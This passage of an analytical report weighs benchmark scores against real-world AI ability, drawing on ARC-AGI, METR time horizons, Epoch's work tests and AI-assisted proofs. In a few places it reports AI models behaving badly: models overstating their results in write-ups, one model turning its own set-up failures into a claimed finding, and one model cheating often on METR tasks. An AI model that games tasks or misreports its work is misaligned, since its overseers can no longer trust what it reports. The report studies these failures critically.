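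The orbit model failed partly because it was designed to receive positions as arbitrary codes, so it had to learn which codes stood for neighbouring points. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary coordinates instead, added noise during training and varied how many past positions the model received. The model's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly when the model received 100 past positions, and the force almost perfectly when it received only two.

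The version that saw more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing by prediction error would therefore have picked the model that fitted ellipses over the one that encoded forces. This is a small example of what the critics describe, although an ellipse does correctly describe an orbit. Finding that a network encodes the force also does not show that it would use the force in a new task, which is what Vafa's team had tested.

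### Puzzles designed to resist preparation

The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI tests in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. The organisers keep the official test puzzles private. A second version, released in March 2025, takes people about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first.

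Language models did badly on the first version until developers trained them to reason at length. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 has reached 98.5 percent on the first version and 95.8 percent on the second.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, thinks preparation explains part of the rise. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, millions of times. This can work without leaked private puzzles because the practice puzzles cover nearly every kind of rule. As evidence, the foundation cites the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched numbers to the colours ARC uses although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had evidently seen ARC data, but the foundation leaves open whether Google had targeted the test. OpenAI said it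 trained o3 on 75 percent of the first version's public training puzzles, which are intended for that use.

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. A game qualifies only if at least two of ten people complete it on first sight. The score for a level is

(h/a)²,

where *h* is the number of actions in a typical successful human attempt and *a* is the model's number, with a cap on the reward for beating people. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs ten scores 1 percent.

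The test has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which the designers deliberately made different from the public games. Before the launch, they hired researchers to write scaffolds for three public games and tried them on the rest. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another, so such preparation did not carry over reliably.

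When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2 percent for that model in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard scaffold and 99.9 percent with another. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

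OpenAI had already complained about this in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, arguing that commercial developers adapt their scaffolds to each model, while ARC's was deliberately generic. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely quoted jump from 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9 percent for Astra compared results from different scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain for two months.

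Unlike the coaching that failed to carry over, the better scaffold contains no strategies for ARC's games. A person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would also play badly. With this scaffold, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. This result is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, one of the signs of understanding used in this report.

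The first two versions provide much weaker evidence of that ability, as ARC Prize's results for four models show.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Practice on puzzles could produce such a gap, but so could a real difference in the ability to explore and plan, which only the games require. Differences in scaffolds may also account for some of the gap, but the table does not list the scaffold used for each score.

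Developers may have prepared for the games as well. Chollet predicted in February that scores would rise fast if large laboratories targeted the games. ARC Prize does not say whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, so it is unclear how much of the result is general ability. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but not artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

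### What benchmark scores have in common

If developers trained separately for each test, a model's result on one benchmark would be a poor predictor of its result on another. Researchers can check this with factor analysis. They calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks is correlated across models, then look for a few underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations.

Suppose every pair of ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7. In principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, the first dimension accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.7)/10, or 73 percent, of the variation in scores, and each of the other nine accounts for 3 percent. If the benchmarks were unrelated, each dimension would account for 10 percent.

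Epoch AI found one strong common dimension in real benchmark results, plus a smaller one. Its Epoch Capabilities Index summarises the common part in a single number. It assumes that a model with ability C will score

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α reflects how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With α = 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88 percent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 percent. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

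Models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on most. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' claim, because training for individual tests would produce high scores on those tests and low scores elsewhere.

But the common dimension may not be general ability. Many recent benchmarks test mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning with answers a program can check, and such tasks suit reinforcement learning. If every laboratory trains its models on them, scores will rise together on all these benchmarks, whether or not the models improve at other kinds of work. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would only make the common dimension look stronger.

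Differences in release date also produce correlations, as differences in companies' computing power do. Newer models have had both more general training and more test preparation than older ones, so a comparison across several years would find a common dimension even if the two were unrelated. A better check would compare models released within a few months of each other and include results from ordinary jobs. If success at work followed the same dimension as the test scores, the case for general ability would be much stronger.

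### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

A higher score after reinforcement learning might mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or only that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. To distinguish these, researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1 percent of attempts. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on the first to 90 percent but lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 1 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving each problem, while the trained model will almost certainly solve the first and never the second, for an average of 50 percent. Training has made the model much more useful to someone who asks once,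 but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) describes this pattern in real models. The team compared base models of several families and sizes with versions trained against automatic graders. They concluded that the base models could already produce all the reasoning the trained versions used, and that the trained versions could no longer find some solutions that the base models could.

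Studies with longer training have had contrary results. Nvidia's ProRL, also from 2025, reported that extended reinforcement learning let a model solve problems that its base model had failed on every attempt.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why the standard method can stall. As in the calendar example, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, and those are the problems that would require new reasoning. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, can take a model past this limit. On this view, the earlier finding describes a limit of a common training method rather than of reinforcement learning in general.

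Pass@k can also overstate a base model's ability. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63 percent of the time. Lucky guesses are much less likely on ARC-AGI-1, where the answer is a whole grid. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, while reasoning models had almost solved it. This suggests that later training adds something, although reasoning models also spend longer on each puzzle and may have been trained on similar ones.

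A buyer benefits when a model's chance of success rises from 1 percent to 90 percent, whatever the source of the improvement. The source matters more for problems at the edge of what a model can do, where a loss of variety could remove the only route to a solution. AI systems have still proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so any such loss has not limited them to problems people had already solved.

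## Performance on open problems and in real work

Developers cannot train a model on the answers to problems that nobody has solved. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped settle several such problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics. Models of the same generation did much worse at ordinary research and office work, where no program can check whether a result is good.

### Proofs with no answer key

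On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, and this determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

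Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs establish that there is no similarly fast method for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. AI wrote both proofs, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

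How much humans contributed is disputed for a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 agents in 88 hours, that these equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting its method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, for the case with no outside force.

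These results rule out the simplest version of the critics' claim, that models can only repeat what they have practised. Solving a new problem is one sign of understanding, and mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for decades. But people had posed every problem, so the models did not have to decide what was worth proving. Companies also announce their successes, and nobody outside the companies knows how many other famous problems the same models have failed to solve.

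### What a proof checker rewards

Each of these proofs has a version that a computer can check. Lean, the language used for the Riemann and VP ≠ VNP proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic.

Unlike most graders, the proof checker can only be satisfied by solving the problem as stated, so a developer who optimises for the evaluation also gets the work done. The unit tests for the calendar program covered three years, so code that simply contained the answers for those years could pass, whereas a proof about all years has to cover every year.

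Reliable checking matters more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose agents make 10,000 attempts at a problem, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of success. On average two will be right, and a proof checker will accept only those two. A grader that accepts 1 percent of wrong answers would also let through about 100 mistakes, so only about 2 percent of the accepted answers would be right. Extra computing power therefore helps far more when the grader is strict.

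A proof checker cannot confirm that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. People have to check this, because a faulty definition could turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Lean also does not check whether anyone can follow the argument. It accepts both the first version of the proof, which had 17 million lines, and a version from five days later, which had 76,000.

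Proofs in ordinary prose are easier to get wrong than formal proofs. In October OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step.

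### Research that people have to judge

Inventing a better way to train AI models is an open problem too, and researchers can measure the result, but every measurement requires a training run. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to match a recent human method that they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and because they already knew of the method, their results are weak evidence about invention.

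Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Although two projects are a small sample, they are informative because the agents had the same background information for the engineering as for the research, and only the research failed.

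*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests research judgement on its own. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one, and its score is how often it agrees with experts. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing would reach 60 percent about one time in 30, so even the best model may have had little skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test has too few pairs to show that judgement has got worse, but the results show no sign of the rapid progress seen in mathematics.

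### Epoch's own jobs

Epoch AI also tests models on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the output by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, one of which was GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

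The percentages are on different scales, but 65 percent was well short of a pass. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement.

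Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. The table shows the results for the two leading models alongside their scores on Epoch's benchmark index. The October index scores come from Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Month of work test | Benchmark index | Work requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 166 | 65% |
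| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 164 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Roughly level with GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% |

In October the two models were close on both measures. In November they were still close on the index but 17 points apart on real work, so a buyer who relied on the index would have missed a large difference. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November test met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. Yet Mowshowitz (2026) credits Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

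No model passed any task partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. A set that loses tasks as models master them will always make models look unready. The ranking also depends on the kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but found it bad at software engineering.

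### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time, is the best-known attempt to express test results in terms of human work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple version, a model with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

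1/(1 + t/h).

A model with a four-hour horizon would then complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 67 percent of two-hour tasks and 33 percent of eight-hour tasks.

In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reported that the leading models' time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human task times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

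A doubling of an AI's time horizon is also harder to interpret than it sounds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a developer than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A more serious objection is that the test covers the work developers already train for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. Most tasks of about that length came from hacking competitions or machine-learning engineering, and METR had published descriptions of them. Companies have their own reasons to train models for both kinds of work, so horizons could rise quickly without a similar improvement elsewhere.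 In the comments on the essay, a METR employee showed that the exponential trend still holds with a different curve. One of the original paper's authors agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks are among the main reasons people misread the results.

Strong models have since become too capable for the test to measure precisely. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a range of five to 66 hours. Longer tasks would narrow this range, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were even less certain because the model cheated so often. Lee adds that the test's tasks are well defined and self-contained, whereas real jobs depend on other people and often have changing goals.

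METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly gaining the skills that AI research needs, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are therefore improving at hard-to-check work too, from a lower starting point.

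### Results inside the labs

Developers now publish some figures on how well agents do the work of the developers' own staff. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

According to The Rundown AI's summary of OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents finished 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That implies a time horizon of roughly two or three hours on real work, while METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was about 11 hours. The improvement since March is hard to interpret because researchers also changed what they delegated.

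*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts models' scores on Epoch's index into METR time horizons. At 80 percent success, these horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 percent of delegated tasks fail whatever the model does, perhaps because a file is missing, the model must complete about 94 percent of the others to succeed 80 percent of the time overall. In the simple formula above, a model with a four-hour horizon then has an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes instead of an hour. If 19 percent of tasks are impossible, the 80 percent horizon falls to three minutes. Comparisons at 80 percent can therefore exaggerate the gap between what a model can do on tests and what it can do at work.

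Agents can also be useful without finishing most tasks alone. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and METR measured the improvement with benchmarks, so the result could partly reflect better preparation for tests. When OpenAI asked its researchers about main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

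### Does the gap grow as checking gets harder?

The evidence so far suggests that the gap between a model's test scores and its useful work widens as results become harder to check. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs a grader, and graders that are reliable and inexpensive to run exist mostly for mathematics and code. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI capabilities in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Even in programming, maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing SWE-bench solutions written by older agents.

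A model may instead fail because it lacks context, such as things a company's employees know but nobody has written down. Missing context probably accounts for some failures at Epoch and OpenAI. It explains less about TASTE or METR's philosophy task, where the text contains most of what a judge needs, although experts may also draw on experience of which projects tend to work. It doesn't explain Fable's cluttered chart very well either, since the model had plenty of examples.

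Agents may also lose track of long tasks. In 2025 METR observed that they seemed to have more trouble carrying out a sequence of actions than with the individual steps. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a 69-step task only half the time. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because models have failed at short tasks that require judgement and succeeded at very long proofs. Length also matters less when a model can check its work. If it catches and repairs half its errors, it can finish a 138-step task half the time, and a proof checker or unit tests help it find those errors.

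Lack of practice is the hardest alternative explanation to separate out, because developers give models far more practice at tasks with automatic graders than at tasks that people have to judge. A model's weakest tasks are therefore often both the hardest to check and the least familiar. If lack of practice is the cause, developers could close the gap by paying people to grade more work. This explanation would still support the critics' account of selection, because the cost of grading would have determined what the models learned.

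Some results do not fit the hypothesis. Epoch could measure the benefit of a new training method exactly, and the models still achieved little of it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Yet code is usually easier to test than most office work. In such cases, the size of the existing software or the cost of each trial may matter more than whether a program can grade the result.

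An experiment could test whether models do worse at hard-to-check tasks because they lack practice or because the work is hard to check. A developer would give a model as much practice at one such task as models get at coding, have experts grade it, and then test the model on new work of the same kind. If the model became as good at the task as it is at coding, lack of practice was the main problem. If it didn't, the experts' disagreements probably made the training signal too noisy. With 10,000 practice tasks and eight attempts at each, the experts would make 80,000 judgments. At 15 minutes per judgment and $50 an hour, that would cost $1 million, which a leading developer could easily afford.
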